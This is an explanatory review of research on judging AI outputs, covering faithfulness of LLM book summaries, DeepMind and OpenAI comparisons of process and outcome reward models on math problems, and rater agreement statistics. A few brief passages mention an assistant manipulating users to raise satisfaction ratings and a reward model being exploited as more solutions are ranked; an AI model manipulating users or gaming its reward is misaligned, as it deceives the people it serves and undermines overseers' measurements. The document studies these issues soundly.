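Judging whether the summaries were true required people who had read the novels. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) kept the cost down by hiring people who had already read them for pleasure. Fourteen native English speakers listed recent books they had read, and the researchers chose 26 of these. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. An annotator marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, usually with quotations from the book, and then commented on the summary as a whole. The annotation took about 11 hours per book, not counting the time spent reading it.

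| Model | Longest chunk of text (tokens) | Claims marked faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% | 62% |

In all but five of the summaries, an annotator faulted or couldn't verify at least one claim. The unfaithful claims were mostly about events or the state of a character or relationship, as in Wu and colleagues' list. Refuting about half of them required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary said that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business. The annotator rejected this because the father bribes people to help his son get the job he wants.

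The models with large chunks could process most or all of a typical book at once, and annotators criticized their summaries less often for getting events in the wrong order. But GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were no more faithful than GPT-4's, despite its larger chunks. This suggests that small passages weren't the only source of error, though the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition.

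Kim and colleagues' study also decomposed feedback, by having annotators judge single claims. The important differences from OpenAI's training were that the annotators knew the whole book and also commented on the whole summary. Without those comments, the researchers would have missed the omissions, because a list of a summary's claims doesn't include the ones it should have made. Claude 3 Opus had the best record on individual claims, but annotators still found something important missing from about half of its summaries.

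An experiment with automatic judges shows that even a passage chosen by someone who knows the answer may not contain enough context to judge a claim. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 723 claims about seven of the books and asked it to identify the 69 that annotators had marked as unfaithful. They scored it from 0 to 1, rewarding it for finding false claims and penalizing false alarms. It scored 0.26 with the quotations that the annotators had picked as evidence, 0.25 with five passages retrieved by a search program, and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the entire book, which Kim and colleagues still considered too unreliable. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) collected matched true and false claims from readers of 67 recent novels, and annotators confirmed that the largest share of the pairs required reasoning over the whole book.

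### Do models that read the whole book make the same errors?

A model that is given the whole chapter has enough context to tell a dance from a marriage proposal. Omissions and uneven emphasis have proved more persistent. OpenAI's summarizer tended to focus on the earlier parts of a book, while models with long context windows tend to focus on the end. Chang and colleagues saw this in 2023, when Claude 2, working with chunks of 88,000 tokens, left the first generation's story out of its summary of a novel about several generations of a family. Kim and colleagues found too much emphasis on the ending in at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries.

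The bias toward endings that Hicke and colleagues measured in 2026 was stronger in larger models and when the models received the full text. But coverage had improved. Wikipedia's plot summaries skipped 22% of a novel's chapters on average, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4, 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over 40% for some small models. By this measure the best models leave out no more of a book than people do, but a summary can mention a chapter and still omit what matters in it.

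A model given the full text of a book may not make full use of it. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. For most books, they chose the summaries written from the full text. For a few, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some comparisons favored the summaries written from memory. The researchers read a sample themselves and generally agreed with the models' judgments. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* left out parts of the poem.

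Human raters still prefer summaries by people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), raters ranked human-written summaries against those of five models without knowing which was which. The human-written summary ranked higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, it led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on how informative and how faithful the summaries were, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat it on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. Coherence is the only one of these three qualities that a reader can judge without knowing the source. The figures combine five collections of texts, only one of which consists of extremely long documents, so they aren't specific to books. Even so, they nearly reverse the complaint in 2021 that the model's summaries read like lists of events.

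A summary written in one pass also comes without a tree of intermediate summaries, so a reader who doubts a claim has to search the book or rely on another model to check it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models check summaries of texts between about 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors, many of them planted by the researchers, and finding them requires comparing different chapters. The researchers tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the task remained challenging.

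## How were solutions labeled step by step, and what did the labels gain?

Math problems, unlike summaries of novels, have answer keys, so researchers could test whether a process reward model (PRM), trained on step labels, picked better solutions than an *outcome reward model* (ORM), trained on final answers alone. DeepMind compared the two in 2022 and found little difference in how often the chosen answers were right. OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 on harder problems and found a clear advantage for the PRM. Both sets of problems have long been too easy for language models, so the scores now matter only for what they show about the two kinds of supervision.

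### DeepMind's raters looked for the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. Their language model had 70 billion parameters and wrote its solutions one step per line. A rater saw the problem, a reference solution from the collection and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a *major mistake*, if there was one. Under the instructions, a step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct answer. For example, if a problem asks for the price of three boxes, a step that sets out to find the price of five may state nothing false, but the model would still have to undo it.

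Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and that one mark determined the label for every step. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. A later step was labeled incorrect even if its arithmetic was flawless, because each label describes the solution up to that point rather than the step alone.

The team had a small budget for raters and spent it on difficult problems, those where the model's most common answer was wrong. Raters saw three solutions to each problem. After removing ambiguous problems and the work of unreliable raters, the researchers had 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. At first they also asked raters to rewrite the faulty step, but they gave this up. Some raters stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the model was following a different, valid approach, and the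 researchers had no easy way to measure whether two raters' corrections agreed.

The labels for the ORM required no raters. A program compared each solution's final answer with the answer key and labeled every step "correct" if the answer matched and "incorrect" if it didn't. The researchers could therefore train the ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems, more than 400 times as many solutions as the raters had marked. Because the PRM had so little data, Uesato and colleagues made it by slightly adjusting the finished ORM with the step labels instead of training it from scratch. The two reward models therefore had most of their training in common.

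After each step, the ORM estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while the PRM estimates the chance that the solution contains no mistake so far.

### Similar answers, worse reasoning

Uesato and colleagues also compared two ways of training the model that writes the solutions. In the first, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt (*few-shot* prompting). It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program removed those with wrong answers, and the model learned to imitate the rest. The researchers ran five rounds of this. In the second, called behavioral cloning, the model learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues counted this as process supervision because people had supplied every step.

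Each system has two error rates. The *final-answer error* is the share of test problems that it got wrong. The *trace error* is the share of its correct answers that had at least one wrong step in the solution. To measure the trace error, raters checked each system's solutions to 200 problems that it had got right.

| Training of the model that writes solutions | How the system picks one of 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
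|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Few-shot start, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
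| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Under majority voting, where a system gives the final answer that comes up most often, the model trained on final answers and the model trained by imitation were about equally accurate. Training on final answers used one to four tokens of human text per problem, while imitation used hundreds, so outcome labels were more efficient if only the answer matters. But the model trained on final answers reached its correct answers through a wrong step more often, 19.8% of the time compared with 11.4% for the imitation model.

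One of its solutions contains such a step. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days? The model correctly calculates that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gets the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad. Multiplying by 2 was correct, and only the stated reason is nonsense. A trace error is an error in the text, and the researchers cautioned that the text doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. This solution would still be a poor explanation to give a student, which was one of the uses they had in mind.

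When a reward model chose among the imitation-trained model's solutions, the trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% with the ORM and to 3.5% with the PRM, so most of the gain didn't require step labels. Raters disagreed about so many of the solutions that a gap of one point means little. The PRM's trace error would be 0.5% if a solution counted as wrong only when both raters objected, and 6.5% if one objection was enough. For the ORM, the corresponding figures would be 0.6% and 8.3%.

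A reward model also helps a system decide when not to answer. When the imitation-trained model was allowed to decline the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions the PRM scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, a factor of five. The error of the model trained on final answers fell by only a factor of three. Uesato and colleagues suggested that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when sound steps accompany right answers, but said this needed more study.

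They also tried using the reward models to choose each step. The system wrote many candidates for the next step, kept the best, and continued from there, instead of writing 96 complete solutions and choosing one. This increased the final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all the candidates for a step made the same mistake, so the reward model had no good one to choose. Complete solutions differed more because small variations in the early steps led to larger ones later.

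### The outcome reward model learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Yet its predictions matched the raters' step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it had trained on.

Part of the reason is probably that the ORM scores each step without seeing the steps that follow. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 5. The outcome labels mark all six steps as incorrect, but the step labels mark the first four as correct. When the ORM scores step 3, its input contains three correct steps and no sign of the later mistake. A high score is then a reasonable prediction, and it matches the step label but not the outcome label.

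This can't be the full explanation, because even on the last step, when the ORM had the complete solution, its predictions agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels. There the two kinds of labels differ only if the answer is right and an earlier step is wrong. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for a model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer and compare it with the solution's. If so, the ORM learned to check reasoning because that was the easiest way to predict whether an answer was correct.

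If so, it would explain another surprising result in the table. The few-shot model trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, even when the ORM chose its solutions. Training the model instead to get high scores from the ORM reduced this to 5.5%, although those scores only predicted whether the final answer was right. The imperfect predictions apparently penalized bad steps that checking the final answer did not.

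Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same result outside math. In math, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict answers also learns a good deal about steps. In other tasks, bad behavior can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would not learn to penalize the manipulation.

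Even within mathematics, the effect of giving feedback only on outcomes depends on the model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked models trained this way. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a system trained to reason at length, got better at judging answers and at finding faulty steps. Another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rapidly improved at judging answers but later got worse at finding faulty steps.

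### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

For a harder test, Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems like those in high-school math competitions. They started with a version of GPT-4 that had learned only to predict text and trained it to put each step of a solution on a new line. They did not change this *generator* afterward.

Marking the solutions took expertise. In his talk on the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) recalled that the team spent a lot of time working out how to recruit raters. It ended up with PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job like a teaching assistant's, but slightly better paid.

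These raters gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive** meant that the step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and moved the solution forward.
- **Neutral** meant that it met the same standard but made no progress, for example because it only restated the problem. In practice, raters also used this label for doubtful cases, such as a step that was subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that was technically valid.
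- **Negative** covered everything else.

By this standard, a true statement could be labeled negative if it depended on a calculation that a rater couldn't easily check. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count those steps as good or bad.

DeepMind's raters could see a reference solution. OpenAI didn't show its raters one, to avoid biasing them toward one way of solving the problem, but it did give them the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings.

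In the first phase of the project, raters labeled several alternatives for each step, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from one of the good steps. This was cumbersome because many alternatives were nearly identical, and some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks without making progress. The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final collection. In the second phase, the generator wrote each full solution first, and raters then labeled its steps in order, stopping at the first negative one.

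One problem in the collection is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The generator's solution begins by restating the goal and proposing to factor both numbers. The rater marked both steps as neutral. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the rater marked it as negative. The other 13 steps received no labels.

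Raters supplied 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers set aside labels used for checking raters and labels from unfinished tasks, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues published the full collection, including the labels they had set aside, as PRM800K. It has about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's project.

### Why stop at the first mistake?

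Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. The first was to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labeling later steps would have given the process reward model (PRM) a larger advantage and made it harder to tell what caused a difference in results.

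The second reason was the amount of labeling work. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to read until they find a mistake or reach the end, so marking the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. MATH has an answer key, so outcome labels took no human work, but Lightman and colleagues expected that more complex subjects often wouldn't have an answer key.

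Unlike passage-level judgments of a novel, then, step labels save raters little reading. What they add is information, for about the same work.

For the greatest-common-factor problem, an ORM learns only that something went wrong in 16 steps. It has to infer the error by comparing many such solutions with the few that succeed. A PRM learns that the first two steps were fine and the third was not. Lightman and colleagues believed this more specific feedback explained the PRM's strong performance.

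### Showing raters the solutions that fooled the model

Most of a generator's wrong solutions are obviously wrong, and a PRM that already recognizes them learns little from another label. Lightman and colleagues therefore used *active learning*, in which a model helps choose the examples people label. They looked for *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. If the automatic answer check was right, as it usually was, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. The check couldn't locate the mistake, so they asked a rater to find it.

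The second phase had ten rounds. In each, the generator wrote multiple solutions to every problem, the latest PRM ranked them, and raters received the wrong-answer solutions that ranked highest. The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

The procedure skewed the data toward wrong answers. Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first. About three quarters of the labeled steps in the second phase were still correct, because a solution usually contains several good steps before its first bad one. The outcome check determined which solutions people read, so raters rarely saw one with a right answer and had few chances to mark errors that the check can't detect, like the trace error in the face-mask problem.

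### From step labels to one score

A PRM is a language model that predicts, after the last token of each step, which label a rater would give. Training raises the probability of the label the rater gave. The finished PRM can grade every step of a new solution in a single pass.

To get one score for the whole solution, the researchers multiplied the step probabilities, counting neutral steps as correct. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.90, and twenty give about 0.67.

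If the probabilities are accurate, a longer solution deserves its lower score, because each step is another chance to go wrong. But a PRM may give 0.98 to a step that is certainly correct, such as a restatement of the problem, and this lowers the solution's score. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that multiplying creates a slight bias against solutions with many steps, and *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a test of ways to combine step scores, treats this kind of length bias as well established.

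An alternative is to use the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. Both of the solutions above then get 0.98, regardless of length. But this score depends only on the worst step, so a solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70 gets the same score as a solution with five steps at 0.70. Multiplying the step scores gives these two solutions about 0.67 and 0.17. However, it also gives about 0.67 to the solution with twenty steps at 0.98, although a reader would probably worry more about the solution with one obviously weak step.

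In practice the choice of rule hardly mattered. Lightman and colleagues tried each rule with neutral steps counted as good and then as bad, and the PRM's results ranged only from 77.4% to 78.2% of test problems, a difference of four problems out of 500. With neutral steps counted as good, multiplying the scores gave the best result, 78.2%, and taking the lowest score gave 77.6%. Either rule makes sense only if a step's score measures the quality of that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that when the training labels are computed from how often a solution goes on to succeed, both rules do worse than using the last step's score.

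### Picking one solution out of 1,860

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by *best-of-N* selection. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring solution. The MATH collection originally had 5,000 test problems. The researchers moved 4,500 of them into the training data because they were running out of problems to label, and tested on the remaining 500.

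Lightman and colleagues reported that, given 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did so for 72.4%, or 29 fewer problems, and a majority vote, which requires no reward model, did so for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

In his talk, Lightman gave 50.3% as the best result on MATH before GPT-4. GPT-4 with a simple vote already reached nearly 70%, so most of the improvement since then came from the stronger generator, and the step labels added the last few points.

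A reward model is most useful when right answers are rare. On one test problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the generator was right about once in a thousand attempts. Perhaps two of its 1,860 solutions were correct, so a vote would almost certainly pick a wrong answer. The PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues chose this example to show the PRM at its best, and it failed to catch errors in some other solutions. In his talk, Lightman said that giving the model tools such as a calculator had not so far raised the result above 78%, partly because the PRM was already good at rejecting solutions with arithmetic slips.

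On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results declined slightly as the number of solutions increased, while the PRM's results on the same solutions did not. With more solutions to rank, there is a greater chance that one of them is wrong in a way the ORM does not detect. This is a mild form of what happened to the Atari player trained against a frozen reward model.

GPT-4's training data might have included some of the MATH problems, so the researchers also used exams published after that data was collected. These were Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 math competitions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question.

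| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM was the best of the three on every exam, including two outside mathematics. The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three Advanced Placement exams, and its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competitions. Each exam is short, so these differences are rough. On AP Physics, the PRM led the vote by about two questions.

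All these results measure whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with a wrong step and a right answer counted as a success, whichever reward model picked it. The 78.2% therefore doesn't measure how often the PRM chose a solution that was sound throughout, which is what its raters judged.

### A large model in place of the raters

Lightman and colleagues pointed out that the main comparison wasn't a fair test of the two kinds of labels. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions to each problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's solutions came from active learning and were mostly wrong, so training the ORM on them alone wouldn't have worked well. Mixing them with random solutions didn't improve the ORM. Some of the ORM's labels were also bad, because the automatic check marked a solution as correct if it reached the right answer, even by faulty reasoning.

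Separating these causes would have required several more collections of human labels. They were too expensive for that, and Lightman said in his talk that the team "only got one go" at the full process. So the researchers used the finished PRM as a substitute for the raters. They had a small generator write between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained small reward models on them. The small models were similar in design to GPT-4 but had used about 200 times less computing power in their initial training. Three series of reward models learned from exactly the same solutions and differed only in their labels:

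1. The large PRM labeled each step up to the first one it considered wrong. A step counted as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, a threshold chosen because the PRM tended to be a little too generous.
2. The large PRM labeled the whole solution as correct only if it approved every step.
3. A program labeled the whole solution by its final answer.

When each model chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on final answers came last.

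The difference between the second and third series shows how much harm the automatic check does by accepting bad reasoning. The same judge supplied the labels for the first and second series, so the difference between those two shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues considered the second series a more relevant comparison than the third because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but they left it to readers to decide.

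This experiment, which involves no new human judgments, is the best evidence in either paper that step labels themselves help. It shows that small models learn more from step labels than from whole-solution labels when a single, consistent judge provides both. Human raters are less consistent, and noisy step labels might lose some of this advantage. The final test did not depend on the large PRM, because a program compared the chosen answers with the answer key.

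The researchers also used this setup to test active learning. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labeling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that this model found most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. From the trend in the results, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labels on these solutions were 2.6 times as useful for training as labels on random ones, so about 40 selected solutions taught a model as much as 100 random ones.

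The researchers had less success when they retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had done ten times while collecting PRM800K. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The results therefore support showing raters convincing mistakes, but not repeatedly retraining the selecting model.

### Did the two papers disagree?

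DeepMind's step labels barely reduced the final-answer error, from 14.8% with the ORM to 14.1% with the PRM. OpenAI's raised the share of right answers by almost six percentage points. Lightman and colleagues noted that they had used a more capable model, harder problems and far more step labels than DeepMind, and they thought the number of labels explained the apparent conflict. In their small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels. DeepMind had made roughly that comparison, with step labels for 1,560 solutions and outcome labels for hundreds of thousands. The PRM did better when both models had equal amounts of data, or when there were enough step labels.

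This explanation fits the evidence from both projects, but nobody tested it by collecting more step labels for GSM8K. DeepMind's design may also have hidden a difference between its PRM and its ORM. The PRM was a lightly adjusted copy of the ORM, so the two were bound to choose many of the same solutions. The ORM's predictions also already matched 85% of the human step labels, so there was less to gain from training on them.

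One could also read the same curves as favoring outcome labels. If many cheap outcome labels can match a few expensive step labels, a developer with an answer key might just generate more solutions. In his talk, Lightman suggested that a lot more data might close the gap that remains after removing solutions with faulty reasoning.

Later theory gives this idea some support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps, provided the training data covers the relevant situations well enough. The additional data required grows at most as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially, though it can still be large. Any advantage of step labels in experiments would then probably come from weaknesses in current training methods. Developers who have to use those methods would still get that advantage.

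Step labels can also be a disadvantage. According to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), PRMs do well when solutions are short and the labels are clean, as in the mathematical projects. A PRM scores every step, so its errors can add up as solutions get longer, while an ORM scores the solution only once. The paper recommends ORMs when labels are noisy, and also for long solutions in which the model often makes a mistake and then recovers. Under the multiplication rule, a low score for a corrected mistake lowers the score of the whole solution, even if everything after the correction is sound.

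### A safer method that also worked better?

In AI safety, an *alignment tax* is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. A high tax gives developers a reason to choose a less safe method. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer, and their PRM also found more right answers, so they concluded that the tax was negative. In its announcement of the project, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI limited this conclusion to mathematics and said that nobody knew how far it would extend.

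The performance part of this claim has good support, at least for choosing among finished solutions, but the safety part rests on an argument because the experiments measured only final answers. The announcement said process supervision directly trains a model to reason in a way that people endorse. In the experiments, however, the step labels were used to train only the PRM. Lightman and colleagues left training the generator on the PRM's scores for later work.

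DeepMind had taken this further step on a small scale. When Uesato and colleagues trained their imitation-based model to get high scores from the PRM, its trace error was 3.8%. Training the same model with the ORM gave 3.4%, not a real difference given how much the raters disagreed. Both were far below the 19.8% of the model trained on final answers and evaluated with majority voting, but the PRM's human step labels had not produced sounder reasoning than the ORM, which was trained without them.

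## How often did raters disagree about the pieces?

DeepMind had two raters check some of the same solutions. The two raters nearly always picked the same step as the first major mistake on the training problems, but among solutions that had reached the right answer, they mostly objected to different ones.

### Choosing the raters

The raters behind these figures had already passed a screening test. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested 91 candidates and admitted 21. Each candidate had to find the first major mistake in each of four solutions, and needed at least three correct answers to pass. The test used only solutions on which three of the researchers agreed unanimously, so it did not show how candidates would judge less clear-cut cases.

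The researchers then gave a fifth of the training problems to two raters each. Four of the 21 raters agreed with their counterparts less than 75% of the time, so the researchers threw out everything those four had labeled. This removed 21% of the training labels and left 530 of the 675 problems. When the researchers looked at the disputed solutions, they found that these four had typically just made errors.

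OpenAI also screened its raters. Before the second phase of labeling, each rater worked through 30 solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. Only raters who matched these marks at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round, removed raters whose work declined too much, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

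This procedure measures agreement with the researchers, not agreement between raters. Two raters who each match the researchers on 23 of the 30 solutions could differ from each other on 14, if their seven misses don't overlap. In their account of the labeling, Lightman and colleagues gave no figure for how often two raters agreed about a step, so there is nothing to compare with DeepMind's numbers. Someone could calculate one from the published PRM800K data, because it has a code for each rater and identifies the test solutions, which went to every rater.

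### High agreement can hide disagreement about errors

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on training problems with two raters, the raters they kept agreed 92% of the time on which step was the first incorrect one. This figure is slightly inflated because the team had used the same problems to decide which raters to remove. They thought the effect was small, since most raters were either clearly consistent or clearly inconsistent.

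For the final evaluation, two raters checked each system's solutions to problems that it had answered correctly. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound. This is slightly lower than 92%, even though the question was simpler because raters no longer had to name the same step to count as agreeing. Also, if nearly all solutions are sound, two raters will agree on most of them even if neither reads carefully.

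*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of objecting but chose the solutions at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.915 on the first incorrect step in the training problems and 0.34 on whether a solution with a correct answer was sound. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

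Uesato and colleagues didn't publish a full table of verdicts for the second figure, but this made-up example fits it. Two raters check 200 solutions, and each objects to 22.

| | Rater B objects | Rater B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A objects | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Rater A accepts | 13 | 165 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The raters agree on 9 + 165 = 174 solutions, or 87%. Each objects to 11% of them, so by chance they would both object to 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%, and both accept 0.89 × 0.89, or 79.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%, and kappa is (87 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4), or about 0.34.

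Almost all the agreement in this example is about solutions that neither rater questioned. Rater A objects to 22 solutions, and rater B objects to only 9 of those. Chance alone would produce two or three shared objections, so the raters are detecting something real, but a developer who relied on only one rater would get a substantially different list of flawed solutions depending on which one they chose.

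The correction for chance makes much less difference on the training problems, because solutions there had about six steps on average and two people choosing steps at random would rarely choose the same one.

Kappa can also understate how well raters agree. When most verdicts are the same, a few disagreements are enough to pull it down. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a project on training models to train other models, had reviewers check three things about the labels on 400 recorded decisions. They agreed most often about the classification of the action, yet its kappa was lower because nearly all their verdicts there fell into one category. DeepMind's 0.34 is partly low for the same reason, since most solutions with correct answers were sound. But DeepMind wanted to measure the rare objections. In the actual results, when at least one rater objected to a solution, both did less than a third of the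 time for each of the ten systems.

Uesato and colleagues thought the raters agreed less in the evaluation because of the solutions they were rating. A solution with a wrong final answer often has a fairly obvious step where it went wrong. If the answer is right, any flaw in the steps didn't affect the result, and whether it counts as a mistake can be a subtle question.

### What the disagreement did to the results

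DeepMind's trace errors are averages over two raters, and they change a great deal depending on whether one objection is enough.

| System | Both raters object | Average | At least one objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Trained on final answers, ORM picks | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
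| Few-shot start, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

The best system's trace error of 3.4% becomes 0.0% if a mistake counts only when both raters object, and 6.8% if one objection is enough. The raters objected to about 14 of its 200 solutions in total, but never to the same one. With so few objections, this could easily happen even if some of the mistakes were real, so we can't tell from these verdicts whether the system made a few reasoning errors or none.

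Some of DeepMind's comparisons come out the same whether an error is counted after one rater's objection or only after two. For example, when a majority vote chose the solutions for both models, the model trained only on final answers had more trace errors than the one that imitated human solutions.

Uesato and colleagues' main findings include a benefit from training the few-shot model on the ORM's scores instead of on final answers, but this benefit is less certain. If one rater's objection is enough to count as an error, the trace error falls from 22.8% to 8.4%. If both raters must object, it rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%, or from about four solutions in 200 to about five. The whole improvement therefore comes from solutions that one rater rejected and the other accepted. It may still be real, because a model that writes fewer questionable steps is arguably better even if those steps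 are not clearly wrong.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and real ambiguity

Two raters can disagree because one wasn't paying attention or didn't understand the mathematics. They can also read the instructions differently, or understand both the step and the instructions and still reach different conclusions. These causes call for different remedies, but a disagreement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

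Screening reduces errors caused by carelessness or lack of skill. The best example is DeepMind's removal of four raters, because the researchers went back to the disputed solutions and could see who was wrong. A second rater also helps, since two careless people will usually make mistakes in different places.

More careful rating doesn't help when the instructions leave a case unclear. One of DeepMind's published examples asks how many fish Anakin and Locsin caught at the beach. The model correctly works out that Anakin caught 19 and Locsin 13, and adds them to get 32. But each line counted as a step, including an empty one before the final answer, and a rater marked that empty line as the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues wrote that they would have considered the solution correct.

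The researchers had picked five examples at random from the solutions with a right answer and a supposed mistake, all by the model trained on final answers. One of the five was a false alarm, but five examples are too few to estimate the total number of false alarms. In another, a rater rejected a step in which 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, probably because the calculation used 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.10. The researchers disputed only the empty line, but a different reader could well accept both solutions. DeepMind's definition of a major mistake gives little guidance on an empty line or a stray digit in the sixteenth decimal place.

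OpenAI's neutral label raises a similar problem because Lightman and colleagues described it in two ways. In the main text of their paper, they apply it to ambiguous steps, such as misleading ones, but in the appendix on labeling instructions, they apply it to correct and reasonable steps that make no progress.

These descriptions put the same steps in different categories. If a solution begins by restating the problem, that step is unambiguous, so a rater following the main text would label it positive, while one following the appendix would label it neutral. A later step that is technically true but misleading would be neutral under the main text, but it should be negative under the appendix because it is hardly "reasonable". In the greatest-common-factor example, the rater followed the appendix.

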